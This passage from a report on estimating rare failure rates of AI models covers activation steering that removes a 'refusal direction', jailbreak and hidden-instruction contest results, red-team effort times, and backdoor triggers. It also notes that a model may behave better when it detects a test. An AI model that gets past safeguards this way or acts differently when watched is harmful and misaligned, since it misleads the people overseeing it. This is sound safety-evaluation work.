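| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6 | 99.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6 | 63.9 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0 | 27.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3 | 17.9 |

Some of the increase may be due to false alarms by the judge, which was another model. If it wrongly flagged one in 10,000 acceptable answers on average, it would have a 63% chance of flagging at least one in a set of 10,000. False alarms probably don't explain most of the result for Llama-3.1-8B, though, unless they were much more common on its answers than on Olmo's.

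Drawing 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues made a deliberately unsafe version of each model and sampled from that. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for 128 harmful requests and for 128 harmless ones, and called the difference between the two averages the "refusal direction". Removing part of this direction while the model writes, a form of *activation steering*, makes it refuse less often.

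Each answer from the unsafe model then gets a weight:

weight = probability of the answer under the original model / probability under the unsafe model

Testers can calculate an answer's probability under each model by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. But small differences between the models compound in long answers, so a few answers can dominate the estimate. If the unsafe model makes every token 1% more likely than the original does, the two probabilities differ by a factor of about 145 after 500 tokens.

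To keep the two models close, Angell and colleagues mixed the original model's probabilities into the unsafe model's at each token. They could also have the unsafe model generate only the beginning of an answer and the original generate the rest. They chose the steering strength, the mixture and the switching point by using the cross-entropy method on a tenth of the requests.

With these settings, they needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than with ordinary sampling. They could estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴ from 500 answers. They checked the estimates against 10,000 ordinarily sampled answers per request and left out requests where none of those answers was harmful. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about the accuracy of estimates well below 10⁻⁴, although some of the published estimates are as low as 5 × 10⁻¹².

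The experiments also showed that a model's failure rate on one request can be a poor guide to its failure rate on a reworded version. The researchers used the model Grok-3 to reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around any defences. For a request asking for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. In a separate check with 100 ordinary answers per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original requests and to 61% of the worst rewordings.

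Yang and colleagues note that tuning a steered model requires examples of the failure, which testers may not have. They instead start from a score that measures how close the model is to producing the failure. They change the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, in small steps that raise this score. A penalty keeps the new model close to the original and becomes stronger when a few answers start to dominate the estimate.

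They tried this on more than 300 events, some with probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹, whose true probabilities they could estimate independently. For the rarest group, where the event was the presence of particular tokens, the method took over 800 times less computation on average than ordinary sampling, including the computation needed to change the weights. With 128 answers per estimate from GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model, typically 95% of estimates for events rarer than 10⁻⁷ were within a factor of 16 of the true probability. The results are impressive at rates close to the company's target, but the larger of the two models had only 2.6 billion parameters, and the events were much easier to define than a wrongful release.

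*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples only from the original model. The method regularly shifts the remaining sampling budget to partly written answers that seem, from the model's activations, most likely to end in failure. It was more efficient and reliable than ordinary sampling in safety-related tests, including some on large modern models.

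The company would have trouble using any of these methods on a rented model because they require access to its weights or activations, though the model's provider could use them. But each calculation gives the elicitation probability of only one request, and the company needs the average over everything its customers might send. A steered model may also fail for different reasons than the original. If the original model releases files because it mistakes forged letters for genuine ones, a version steered to be more willing to release files may produce few failures of that kind.

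### Extrapolating from the riskiest requests

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the probability that each request in a small set will produce a failure, called its elicitation probability, to forecast the highest such probabilities in a much larger set. Even if none of 1,000 test requests produces a failure when sent once, some will be more likely to produce one than others. The probabilities for the riskiest requests may indicate how quickly the risk rises as more requests arrive.

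Let q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one request in n reaches or exceeds. The researchers convert it into a score and assume that the highest scores lie on a straight line:

ψ(n) = −ln(−ln q(n))

ln(1/n) = a · ψ(n) + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend the line to larger n. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the largest value approaches one of three families. One of these, the Gumbel distribution, has a straight tail on this scale. They chose it partly by analogy with how regularly language models improve when trained with more computing power.

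As a simplified example with two measured points, suppose one request in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least one in 10,000. If q is the probability that one request in n meets or exceeds, then on the line through these points, −ln q shrinks by a third each time n grows tenfold.

| One request in | Elicitation probability of at least | Source |
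|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.000001 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 0.017 | Forecast |
| 1 million | 0.065 | Forecast |

A test that samples one answer to each of 1,000 such requests would almost certainly find no failures. Yet the forecast is that a million requests will include one with a 6.5% chance of causing a failure.

To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 requests for each of 19 pieces of dangerous chemical or biological information. They calculated, without sampling, the probability that a model would answer a request with one particular sentence. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

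Across all settings, which used 100 to 1,000 test requests to forecast risk over 10,000 to 90,000, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. The average error on a logarithmic scale corresponded to a factor of 50, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been off by far more than a factor of ten. The method still did much better than fitting a bell curve to all the scores, which underestimated the risk 72% of the time.

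The new method underestimated the risk of failure 34% of the time, far too often for its forecasts to be used as 95% upper bounds. Multiplying each forecast by ten would help, but 28% of the forecasts were too high or too low by more than a factor of ten.

Forecasts were more accurate for answers to multiple-choice questions. Jones and colleagues wrote about 100,000 sets of instructions for an assistant and asked the model questions in which one option was, for example, to seek power or resist being switched off. Forecasts of the highest probability were off by about 15% on average, and 24% of the forecasts were too low. However, these probabilities were much larger to begin with, and multiple-choice answers may not show what a model does in practice.

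The researchers also ran a smaller test with complete answers. They sent 10,000 requests to Claude 3.5 Haiku, took at least 100 answers to each, and counted those that contained a key term. When the highest elicitation probability was below one half in the test set but above it in the larger set, the method predicted the rise 75% of the time.

Angell and colleagues made similar forecasts with their own estimates, using 30% of their reworded requests to predict the worst case among the rest. The forecasts were close, but the split was random, so wordings of the same request appeared in both groups. Predicting the risk of an entirely new request would be harder.

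The company could use the straight-line method if its model gives each decision as a single word and the provider discloses that word's probability. For a request from someone with no right to the file, the elicitation probability is then the probability of "release". From a million such requests, the company could forecast the highest elicitation probability among 365 million. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts that extended to 365 times as many requests, but their numbers of requests were thousands of times smaller. If the model reasons before deciding, the company has to sample many lines of reasoning for each request, which costs far more.

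The company also needs to estimate the total risk from all its requests, since many small elicitation probabilities can add up. Jones and colleagues forecast this total by combining measured probabilities with values from the fitted line. With 1,000 test requests, their forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average. All these forecasts assume that the test requests come from the same distribution as later ones.

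### Estimating rare outputs from a model's internals

Importance sampling requires testers to find failures, which may be harder than estimating how common they are. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) illustrates this with SHA-256, a standard function that converts any text into a string of 256 bits. It is infeasible to find a text that produces a chosen string, but the probability that a random text will do so is easy to estimate as 2⁻²⁵⁶ because the output behaves like a random string.

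Wu and Hilton looked for a similar shortcut in three small language models with one, two and four layers. They gave each model random strings of tokens from eight distributions and asked how often it ranked a given token as the most likely to come next. They ran about 4.3 billion random inputs per distribution and found tokens that ranked first with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method was then limited to 65,536 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to produce most of these events even once.

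One method can estimate how often a model would rank a chosen token as the most likely, without anyone having to find an input that produces it. The method splits each sample's list of activations into two parts and treats the parts as independent. It then combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these artificial samples that would make the chosen token the most likely.

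This method did better than ordinary sampling but worse than importance sampling. Before scoring the methods, Wu and Hilton adjusted each one's estimates with a curve fitted to the known answers, but testers facing an unknown failure rate don't have those answers.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, compared the same methods without this adjustment. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no input that produced the token and returned an estimate of zero. The method that recombines activations avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. The two parts it recombines are uncorrelated by construction but not necessarily independent.

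One proposed replacement for the recombination is *multilevel splitting*, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. The algorithm starts with a set of artificial activations and scores each by how close the target token is to being the most likely. It discards those below a threshold, copies the rest, varies the copies slightly and repeats with a higher threshold. Multiplying together the shares that survive each step estimates the probability of the rare event. If half survive each time, 30 steps reach a probability of about 10⁻⁹.

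These estimates were closer to the truth on average, but they varied more across tokens. Which method is better depends on how heavily each kind of error is penalised. When Parulekar and Liu penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, splitting did best on two of the three models and tied on the third. When they penalised underestimates heavily, the recombination method did best because it tended to overestimate. A company that wants to avoid releasing a model it shouldn't may prefer overestimates.

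Splitting draws its artificial activations from a statistical distribution that the researchers fitted to real ones, so its estimates depend on how good the fit is. Where the fit was poor in the tail, some estimates were far too low. Some artificial activations may not correspond to any possible text. The reference values were also uncertain at the lowest rates, because an event with a probability of 10⁻⁹ occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion runs. Parulekar and Liu haven't tested the method on large models or on natural requests, and they describe its results as diagnostic evidence, not certified bounds.

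### Estimates and guaranteed bounds

An estimate can be good even when the bound is very weak. In the example with letters of authority, 10,000 tests gave an estimate of 10⁻⁷, but only 5,000 of them were requests without a letter. By the rule of three, 5,000 tests without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 6 × 10⁻⁴ on such requests, or about 600 wrongful releases a day.

The same applies to any distribution that testers learn from failures. If half of the tests come from the operational profile and the rest concentrate on known weaknesses, only the first half can put an upper bound on the rate of unanticipated failures. To reach its target this way, the company would need 2.2 billion tests, twice as many as with ordinary sampling.

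Importance sampling can greatly reduce the number of tests needed for a guaranteed bound if the company knows which kinds of requests can't cause failures. For example, if it knew that the model could fail only on requests with a letter, it would need about 110,000 failure-free tests of those requests instead of 1.1 billion across all kinds of requests. The reduction depends entirely on that knowledge, which the company can't get by testing only requests with a letter.

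Extrapolation has the same weakness. Suppose one request in ten million contains a phrase that makes the model release the file every time. Those requests alone put the failure rate at 10⁻⁷, about 37 times the company's target. A million test requests have a 90% chance of not including the phrase, and their elicitation probabilities may lie on a perfectly straight line. A good fit at moderate rates is weak evidence about rates thousands of times lower, as it was for the line that Butler and Finelli fitted to debugging data.

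Jones and colleagues accept that their method relies on assumptions about unseen requests, but point out that the alternatives do too. A direct search for failures can overlook an entire kind of failure, or find one so rare that it will never occur in use. Even the rule of three applies to future customers only if they resemble past ones. Anyone deciding whether to launch a model has to extrapolate somehow, and a forecast at least gives them a number they can check against later data.

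The company could start checking its forecast soon after launch. If it had forecast one wrongful release a year and three occurred in the first month, the forecast would almost certainly be wrong, since the chance of this under a correct forecast is less than one in 10,000. A month without any would be much less informative, because it would happen 92% of the time if the forecast were right and 44% of the time if the true rate were ten times higher. Jones and colleagues also suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability among live requests and updating the forecast as new requests arrive. If that probability rises faster than the line predicts, the company can act before a file goes to the wrong person.

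## What testing can show when users attack the model

The estimates so far assume that customers write requests for their own needs, and that a few of these happen to make the model fail. An attacker deliberately looks for requests that make it fail. Suppose the company's model meets its target of one wrongful release in 365 million requests from ordinary customers. A fraudster then finds a wording that makes it release a stranger's file half the time. No ordinary customer would write this, so it adds nothing to the failure rate that the company measured. But when the fraudster uses it, the model fails about 180 million times as often as the target allows.

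In the formula p = Σ P(x) · F(x), testers could treat the operational profile P(x) and the elicitation probability F(x) as separate. Attackers make P(x) depend on F(x), because they look for requests with a high F(x) and send those. The model's failure rate under attack can lie anywhere between the rate for ordinary customers and the highest F(x) of any request, depending on how well the attackers search. Kaur therefore argues that a harm rate depends on how testers choose requests, what they count as harm and which attackers they have in mind, as well as on the model.

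An average over a fixed list of attacks has the same weakness. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 4.4% of 10,000 machine-written attacks succeeded against a protected version of Claude. An attacker with the results would use one of the roughly 440 attacks that worked rather than pick from the list at random. Jones and colleagues treat the highest elicitation probability among future requests as a rough stand-in for the most effective attack, but attackers aren't limited to requests like those in the test.

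### Attacks that other people copy

The fraudster can also share the wording with others. If 200 people each use it in ten requests, the model releases about 1,000 files, as many as the company's target allows in a thousand years.

These releases are not independent, because one shared attack can cause many of them. If every shared attack leads to 1,000 wrongful releases before the company blocks it, a target of one release a year on average allows one such attack in a thousand years. Nearly every year would then pass without a release, so a clean record is much less informative. A service that met the target exactly would have a 0.005% chance of ten clean years if failures were independent, but a 99% chance if they came 1,000 at a time. In the second case, even a service that averaged ten releases a year would have a 90% chance.

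*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public contest in which participants tried to make 13 models obey instructions hidden in emails, files and web pages without the user noticing. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues found a lot of copying among the attacks. One participant's group of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine of the models.

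The researchers also reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. Forty-four of these attacks had originally worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the contest, and each of the other models was vulnerable to between 44% and 81% of them. But none of the attacks that had originally worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. The company may therefore be vulnerable to an attack developed against a service that uses a different model, especially if that model was hard to break.

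### What attack contests have found

Other organisations have run large *red-teaming* tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model fail. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest in which participants tried to get 22 models to violate their policies. Anthropic twice tested a system meant to stop *universal jailbreaks*, which are techniques that get past a model's safeguards on a wide range of forbidden requests. It first invited testers to attack a prototype over two months, with a reward of up to $15,000, and later let the public attack an improved version for a week.

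| Test | Participants | Attempts | Hours | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype, invited testers | 183 | – | over 3,000 | 0 |
| Improved version, public test | 339 | over 300,000 | about 3,700 | 1 |
| Policy violations, 22 models | almost 2,000 | 1.8 million | – | over 62,000 |
| Hidden instructions, 13 models | 464 | 272,000 | – | 8,648 |

The first two rows count only universal jailbreaks, so their totals can't be compared with those in the other rows. In the public test, four people got answers to all eight forbidden questions, but only one used a technique that Anthropic judged universal. The single success in the table therefore doesn't show how often individual questions got through. All 339 participants passed the first question, and a success rate of just 0.2% across all attempts would mean 600 successes.

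In the two contests with thousands of successes, about 3% of attempts succeeded. This average is of little use to the company. If every attempt had an independent 3.4% chance of succeeding, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 29% of the time. But when the researchers behind the 2025 contest used attacks collected from it, the success rate within ten queries was close to 100% for most models. The attacks also worked on models that were not in the contest.

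The results also depend on whether one counts attempts or scenarios. In the contest with hidden instructions, 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, compared with 8.5% on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Yet participants succeeded against Opus at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios, and against Gemini in all 37. For someone who depends on the model in one of those scenarios, whether a working attack exists matters more than how many attempts failed first.

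Dziemian and colleagues caution against reading their percentages as rates for real use. Unlike most real attackers, participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to provoke. They also chose which models and scenarios to attack, and a few skilled people strongly influenced the results.

Testers can also measure the share of people who succeed in an attack. Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025), in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*, analysed a ten-day contest with 217 active participants. About 98% of them solved the introductory task, but only 34% solved the last one, which had several layers of defence. If ten people, each with a 34% chance of success, attacked that last defence independently, there would be a 98% chance that at least one got through, and that person could tell the others how.

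### Hours without a success

Testers can measure how much effort a successful attack takes. One way is to count expert hours until the first success.

If skilled testers find working attacks at a constant average rate, the rule of three applies with hours in place of tests. H hours without a success then give a 95% upper bound of about 3/H successes per hour. This bound applies only to testers with the same skill and tools. Attackers who are twice as efficient could have a success rate as high as about 6/H per hour.

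The company must compare the bound with the hours that attackers will spend after release. The next table assumes that 200 fraudsters, as skilled as the testers, each spend five hours a week attacking the model, for a total of 52,000 hours a year. It also assumes that testers cost $100 an hour.

| Hours without a success | 95% upper bound per hour | Working attacks a year at that bound | Cost of testing |
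|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.03 | 1,560 | $10,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.003 | 156 | $100,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.0003 | 16 | $1 million |
| 156,000 | 0.00002 | 1 | $15.6 million |

To show that attackers will find no more than one working attack a year, testers need to spend three times as many hours as the attackers will spend that year. The testing in the last row would take almost 90 people working full-time for a year. Even then, a single shared attack could cause 1,000 wrongful releases. Showing that the average is no more than one wrongful release a year would take 156 million hours of testing without a successful attack. If the testers find an attack and the company fixes the weakness, the cautious course is to start counting the hours again from zero, as with any changed program.

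Anthropic's two tests show how quickly the public can match a private testing effort. Invited testers found no universal jailbreak in 3,000 hours, which gave an upper bound of one per 1,000 hours. The public then spent 3,700 hours in one week. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula for a clean record, 3,000 hours without a success leave a 45% chance of another 3,700 without one, so it was not very surprising that somebody found a jailbreak. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic had changed the system between the tests. The public also had an automatic grader that told them immediately whether an attempt had worked, and Anthropic didn't repair any weaknesses during the week.

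The assumption of a constant rate is doubtful. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days of the public test, and four people did in the last two. If effort had been even and success equally likely at any time, the chance of all four successes falling in the last two days would have been less than 1%. Anthropic announced cash prizes on the third day, which may have increased the effort, but participants also had to work through the questions in order and had time to learn what worked.

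When attackers learn from earlier attempts, the same number of testing hours can give very different evidence. If 100 people attack the company's model for ten hours each, they work for 1,000 hours in total but may never find an attack that takes one person 50 hours to develop. The company can avoid this problem by counting *campaigns* of a fixed length, each a series of attempts that can build on what earlier ones revealed. Twenty-five independent 40-hour campaigns also take 1,000 hours. If none succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the chance that the next one will is 11%. At that bound, if 200 fraudsters each ran a similar campaign, about 23 would succeed on average.

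### How long current models hold out

Government testers usually need far less than 1,000 hours to break a model's safeguards. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, the institute's testers found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system they tested, but one model took 40 times as much expert time to break as another released six months earlier. Davies (2025), who leads the institute's red team, gives the times in *State of Jailbreaks* as about ten minutes for the earlier model and about seven hours for the later one.

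Times measured on a few campaigns are imprecise. If a single campaign succeeds after seven hours and the rate of success is constant, a 90% confidence interval for the average time runs from about 2 to 136 hours. If two equally robust models were each attacked in only one campaign, there would also be about a 2% chance that the second took at least 40 times as long to break as the first. The institute's result is therefore fairly good evidence of improvement even on the pessimistic assumption of one campaign per model, but poor evidence that the improvement was exactly 40-fold.

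The time an attack takes also depends on what the attacker wants. Davies reports that it took five hours to get help with biological misuse and ten minutes to get other harmful content. Developers have concentrated their defences on the most dangerous subjects, so the company can't assume that a model with strong safeguards against biological misuse protects customer records equally well.

More recent models are also vulnerable. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) reported that the institute's red team had obtained hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours. The company's 200 fraudsters would together spend six hours on attacks about every hour, on average. They may be much less skilled than the institute's team, but they need to succeed only once.

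In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI measured effort by estimating how much money an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. It found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were much cheaper to break, and the estimated cost differed more than a hundredfold between the most and least secure models.

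Estimating the cost of finding an attack lets the company compare it with the attacker's likely gain. If stolen records sell for $20 each, an attack that yields 1,000 of them is worth $20,000, so spending $14,000 looking for such an attack would be profitable. If the company can block the attack after ten records are released, the attack is worth only $200.

The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* reports that researchers used about 1,500 combinations of attack techniques. If a model withstood 1,500 random combinations, the rule of three implies that up to 0.2% of all such combinations could still work. At that rate, an attacker who tried another 10,000 would find about 20 that worked. The calculation for the researchers' own test is more complicated because an expert chose some of the techniques. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*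 reports that a universal jailbreak has obtained help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol. It also mentions an alleged narrower attack on Claude Fable 5, after which the US government shut down access to the model, days after its launch.

### When a failed attack is evidence

Attackers who adapt do much better than those who work from a fixed list. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) reports hundreds of thousands of attempts, covering 7,826 harmful requests and using four families of automated attack. Fixed disguises almost never worked, and most successes came from attacks that the attacking software kept revising.

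Kaur counts such a campaign as one trial. If an expert sends 100 requests and bases each on the reply to the last, the attempts are neither independent nor alike. To get a second trial, testers must start again with a different person, or a different random seed for an automated attacker, and with no knowledge carried over. Counting all 100 attempts as separate trials would exaggerate the sample size a hundredfold. Kaur considers this the most likely way for evaluators to misuse the analysis in their own favour.

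One trial can still provide a lot of evidence. Let q₁ be the probability that a campaign succeeds against an unsafe model and q₀ the probability that it succeeds against an acceptable one. After n independent campaigns that all fail, the odds that the model is unsafe are multiplied by

[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ

Suppose q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.1. An unsafe model withstands a campaign 10% of the time and an acceptable one 90% of the time, so a failed campaign divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. If the company initially considered the two possibilities equally likely, one failed campaign would lower the probability that its model is unsafe from 50% to 10%, a second to 1.2%, and a third to 0.14%.

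Kaur expresses the same result as 3.17 bits of evidence per campaign, where each bit halves the odds. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 prompts without a harmful reply to provide as much evidence, if the test were distinguishing a harm rate of one in 1,000 from one in 2,000. That is more than twice the number in the largest public suite Kaur examined.

Even if an attack campaign has a high success rate against unsafe models, its success is weak evidence that a model is unsafe when the campaign also tends to succeed against acceptable ones. The table shows this case.

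| Success against an unsafe model | Success against an acceptable model | Odds divided by, one failed campaign | Odds divided by, five failed campaigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 9 | 59,049 |
| 90% | 85% | 1.5 | 7.6 |
| 90% | 90% | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, a failed campaign is equally likely whichever kind of model the testers face, so it provides no evidence about which kind it is. In the middle row, five failed campaigns provide less evidence than a single failed campaign does in the first row. An attack success rate alone doesn't show which of these cases applies.

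These percentages are illustrative, and testers have to measure the real ones. To measure q₁, they need a *positive control*, a model they already know is unsafe. The company could use an early version of its model that releases files to people with forged letters of authority. If the red team can't break that version, its failure to break the new one shows very little. Kaur notes that laboratories often build suitable models but almost never publish how often their attacks on them succeed.

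Measuring how often attack campaigns succeed can take more campaigns than the final test. To show with 95% confidence that the success rate against an unsafe model, q₁, is at least 0.9, testers need 29 successes in 29 campaigns. To show that the success rate against an acceptable model, q₀, is at most 0.1, they need 29 failures in 29 campaigns. If each campaign takes 40 hours at $100 an hour, the 58 campaigns cost $232,000. With only five campaigns against each model, even perfect results would show only that q₁ is at least 0.55 and q₀ is at most 0.45. A failed campaign in the final test might then divide the odds that the model is unsafe by as little as 1.2.

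It is also hard to find a model that testers already know is acceptable, since they are still trying to establish this for their own model. Kaur suggests using an upper limit on q₀ when testers can't estimate it, which gives a cautious figure for the strength of the evidence. If the new model behaves better because it detects the test, the control doesn't reveal this, and the failed campaigns are weaker evidence than the formula implies.

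The result also applies only to models as unsafe as the control. Suppose the new model has a weakness that takes attackers 4,000 hours to find on average. A 40-hour campaign has about a 1% chance of finding it, so a failed campaign is only weak evidence that the weakness is absent. The company would need about 300 failed campaigns, or 12,000 hours, to rule out such a weakness at 95% confidence, which matches the bound of 3/H. Kaur considers it an open question whether adaptive testing can do fundamentally better when failures are rare.

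### Attacks that take several steps

Some harmful tasks require several successes in a row, and testers can examine each step separately. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) worked out what such tests show about a longer campaign. They assume that an AI agent must pass several milestones in order. Testers start the agent just before each milestone and record whether it passes.

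In 2024, Phuong and colleagues published results for two early Gemini models on a task with four milestones. Each model failed all ten attempts at every milestone. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues used these results as an example, asking how many more attempts an agent could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. They counted each try at one milestone as an attempt.

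The answer depends on what happens after a failure.

| After a failed attempt | Attempts allowed |
|---|---|
| The agent returns to the start | 169 |
| The agent keeps the milestones it has passed | 10 |

The calculation starts with the highest success rates that are compatible with forty failures. If all four milestones have the same success rate p, then (1 − p)⁴⁰ = 0.025, which gives p = 8.8%. An agent that returns to the start after each failure must pass all four milestones in a row. The chance of doing so from any given starting point is p⁴, or about one in 16,600. In B attempts there are at most B − 3 starting points, so

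chance of completion ≤ (B − 3) · p⁴

which stays below 1% up to 169 attempts. A more precise calculation by computer raised the limit to 185.

An agent that keeps its progress needs only four successes in total, and they don't have to be consecutive. With p at 8.8%, its chance of getting them is 0.8% in ten attempts and just over 1% in eleven. By 100 attempts the chance is 98%, whereas the limit for an agent that must start again after a failure is still below 0.6%. The forty failures are the same in both cases, so the company can't use them to decide which limit applies.

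The distinction matters for the company if a fraudster has to get past several checks to obtain a file. If every release decision starts in a fresh session, the model has no record of earlier attempts, but the fraudster can still build on them. A forged document that passed the first check yesterday can be used again today while the fraudster works on the next check. Because this progress carries over between sessions, the company should use the stricter limit unless the check itself changes each time.

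Even the stricter limit depends on what Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the *transport assumption*, which the tests don't check. The success rate measured at each milestone must be at least as high as the agent's chance of success there in real use, whatever has happened before. The assumption fails if the agent improves with practice or reaches a milestone in a more favourable state than the testers prepared. The model of the task also excludes shortcuts that skip a milestone. The researchers cite earlier work that found milestone tests can underestimate how often agents complete whole tasks.

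A single weakness that affects every step would also break the assumption that the steps are independent. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the company's model accepts a particular forged document at every check, and otherwise it rejects the document at every check. Testing two checks separately would suggest a 5% success rate for each, and multiplying these rates gives 0.25%. But an attacker with that document passes both checks 5% of the time, because the two successes have the same cause.

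### Kinds of failure nobody has found yet

When testers do find failures, the company can repair those and ask how likely it is that another kind remains. The statistician I. J. Good published an estimate for problems of this sort in 1953, now called the *Good–Turing estimate*. It divides the number of kinds seen exactly once, f₁, by the number of tests, n:

chance that the next test reveals a new kind ≈ f₁ / n

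Suppose testers make 100,000 attempts, sort the wrongful releases by cause, and find 12 causes that occurred exactly once. The estimated chance that the next attempt reveals a new cause is 12 in 100,000. This estimate comes from treating each recorded attempt as if it were the next one and comparing it with all the others. It would reveal a new cause only if its cause appeared in no other attempt, which is true of 12 of the 100,000.

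Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied the estimate to software testing. He ran a fuzzer, a program that generates many random inputs, on software that reads image files, and counted each path through the software's code as a kind. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, the software had not crashed, and 447 paths had occurred exactly once. The estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore 7 × 10⁻⁶. After another 12 hours, the total had reached 124.8 million inputs, 95 paths had occurred exactly once, and the estimate had fallen to 8 × 10⁻⁷.

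Böhme calls this the residual risk. An input that caused the first crash would also count as a new kind, so the chance of a new kind is at least as high as the chance of a new kind of crash. No crashes had occurred, so if the inputs had been independent, the rule of three would have given a tighter upper bound on the chance of a crash, about 2.4 × 10⁻⁸. The Good–Turing estimate is more useful when some failures have already occurred and testers want to know about those they haven't found.

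It is an estimate, however, and its guaranteed accuracy is poor for rare events. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper on false statements by models, quotes a guarantee for n independent draws. With a probability of at least 1 − γ, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives the error as no more than

1/n + 2.42 · √(ln(4/γ) / n)

For 100,000 attempts and 95% confidence, the error is 1.6 percentage points, more than 100 times the estimate of 12 in 100,000. The error shrinks only with the square root of the number of attempts, so testers would need about 3 × 10¹⁸ attempts to reduce it to the company's target rate.

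Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, derived a tighter limit that also lets testers check the result after every test and stop when they like. They imagine a gambler who bets that the chance of a new kind of failure is below some value u. After each test, the gambler's money is multiplied by

1 + w(u − Z)

where Z is 1 if the test revealed a new kind of failure and 0 if it didn't, and w sets the size of the bet. If the true chance is u or higher, the gambler doesn't gain on average, and has at most a 5% chance of ever turning $1 into $20. Reaching $20 is therefore evidence, at 95% confidence, that the chance is below u.

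If the gambler makes the largest bet and no new kinds of failure appear, the money reaches $20 after about 3/u tests, the same number the rule of three gives. The full method spreads the money over bets of different sizes and starting times because new kinds of failure are common early in testing. In trials with records of real coding sessions, the method needed 3,045 sessions on average to show that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%. With an imperfect judge whose verdicts were checked occasionally, it needed only 896 checked verdicts but 8,943 sessions.

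Both methods count kinds of failure without measuring the harm each one does. Li and colleagues point out that sampling can't put an upper limit on expected harm if an event too rare to appear in any test could do unlimited damage. Random tests will also almost certainly miss a secret trigger that someone has planted in the model's training data. The UK AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that such tampering may be easier than people had believed.

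### Why adaptive search biases the estimate

The Good–Turing estimate assumes that every test comes from the same distribution, but an attacker's attempts don't. If a red team tried a variation of every successful attack as soon as it found one, each kind of failure would soon appear at least twice, so f₁ and the estimated chance of a new kind would both be zero. The estimate would be the same whether the team had found every weakness or only the first few.

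Böhme's 2018 experiments gave reasonably accurate results even though the fuzzer adapted to what it found. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021), however, studied fuzzers that use each discovery to choose later inputs and found that the standard estimates were systematically and substantially too low. The chance of finding a particular error rises as such a fuzzer learns. An engineer who relied on the standard estimates might stop a campaign that should have run orders of magnitude longer. The paper offers new estimators that correct for this.

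Estimates of residual risk can also be too high. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme found that a tester who waited for the Good–Turing estimate to fall below a threshold would spend seven times as long as one who used their new estimator. In an analysis based on actual bugs, their estimator's error was one to two orders of magnitude smaller than Good–Turing's.

Li and colleagues let testers change how they choose requests during testing, but require them to know how much more or less likely each request is in the tests than in real use. A company can know this for requests it samples from its own records, but it can't know how likely a fraudster is to send a particular request next year, because the fraudster may choose it in response to the company's defences.

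An estimate from red-teaming can still apply to attackers if the company specifies which attackers it covers. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes the residual risk as the probability that an attacker finds a weakness the tester missed, assuming the attacker has no more resources and no better tools than the tester. This assumption may hold for a lone fraudster on the day of release. It becomes harder to justify as more people attack the model, share what they find and get help from better models.

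## Combining several models or adding a simple checker

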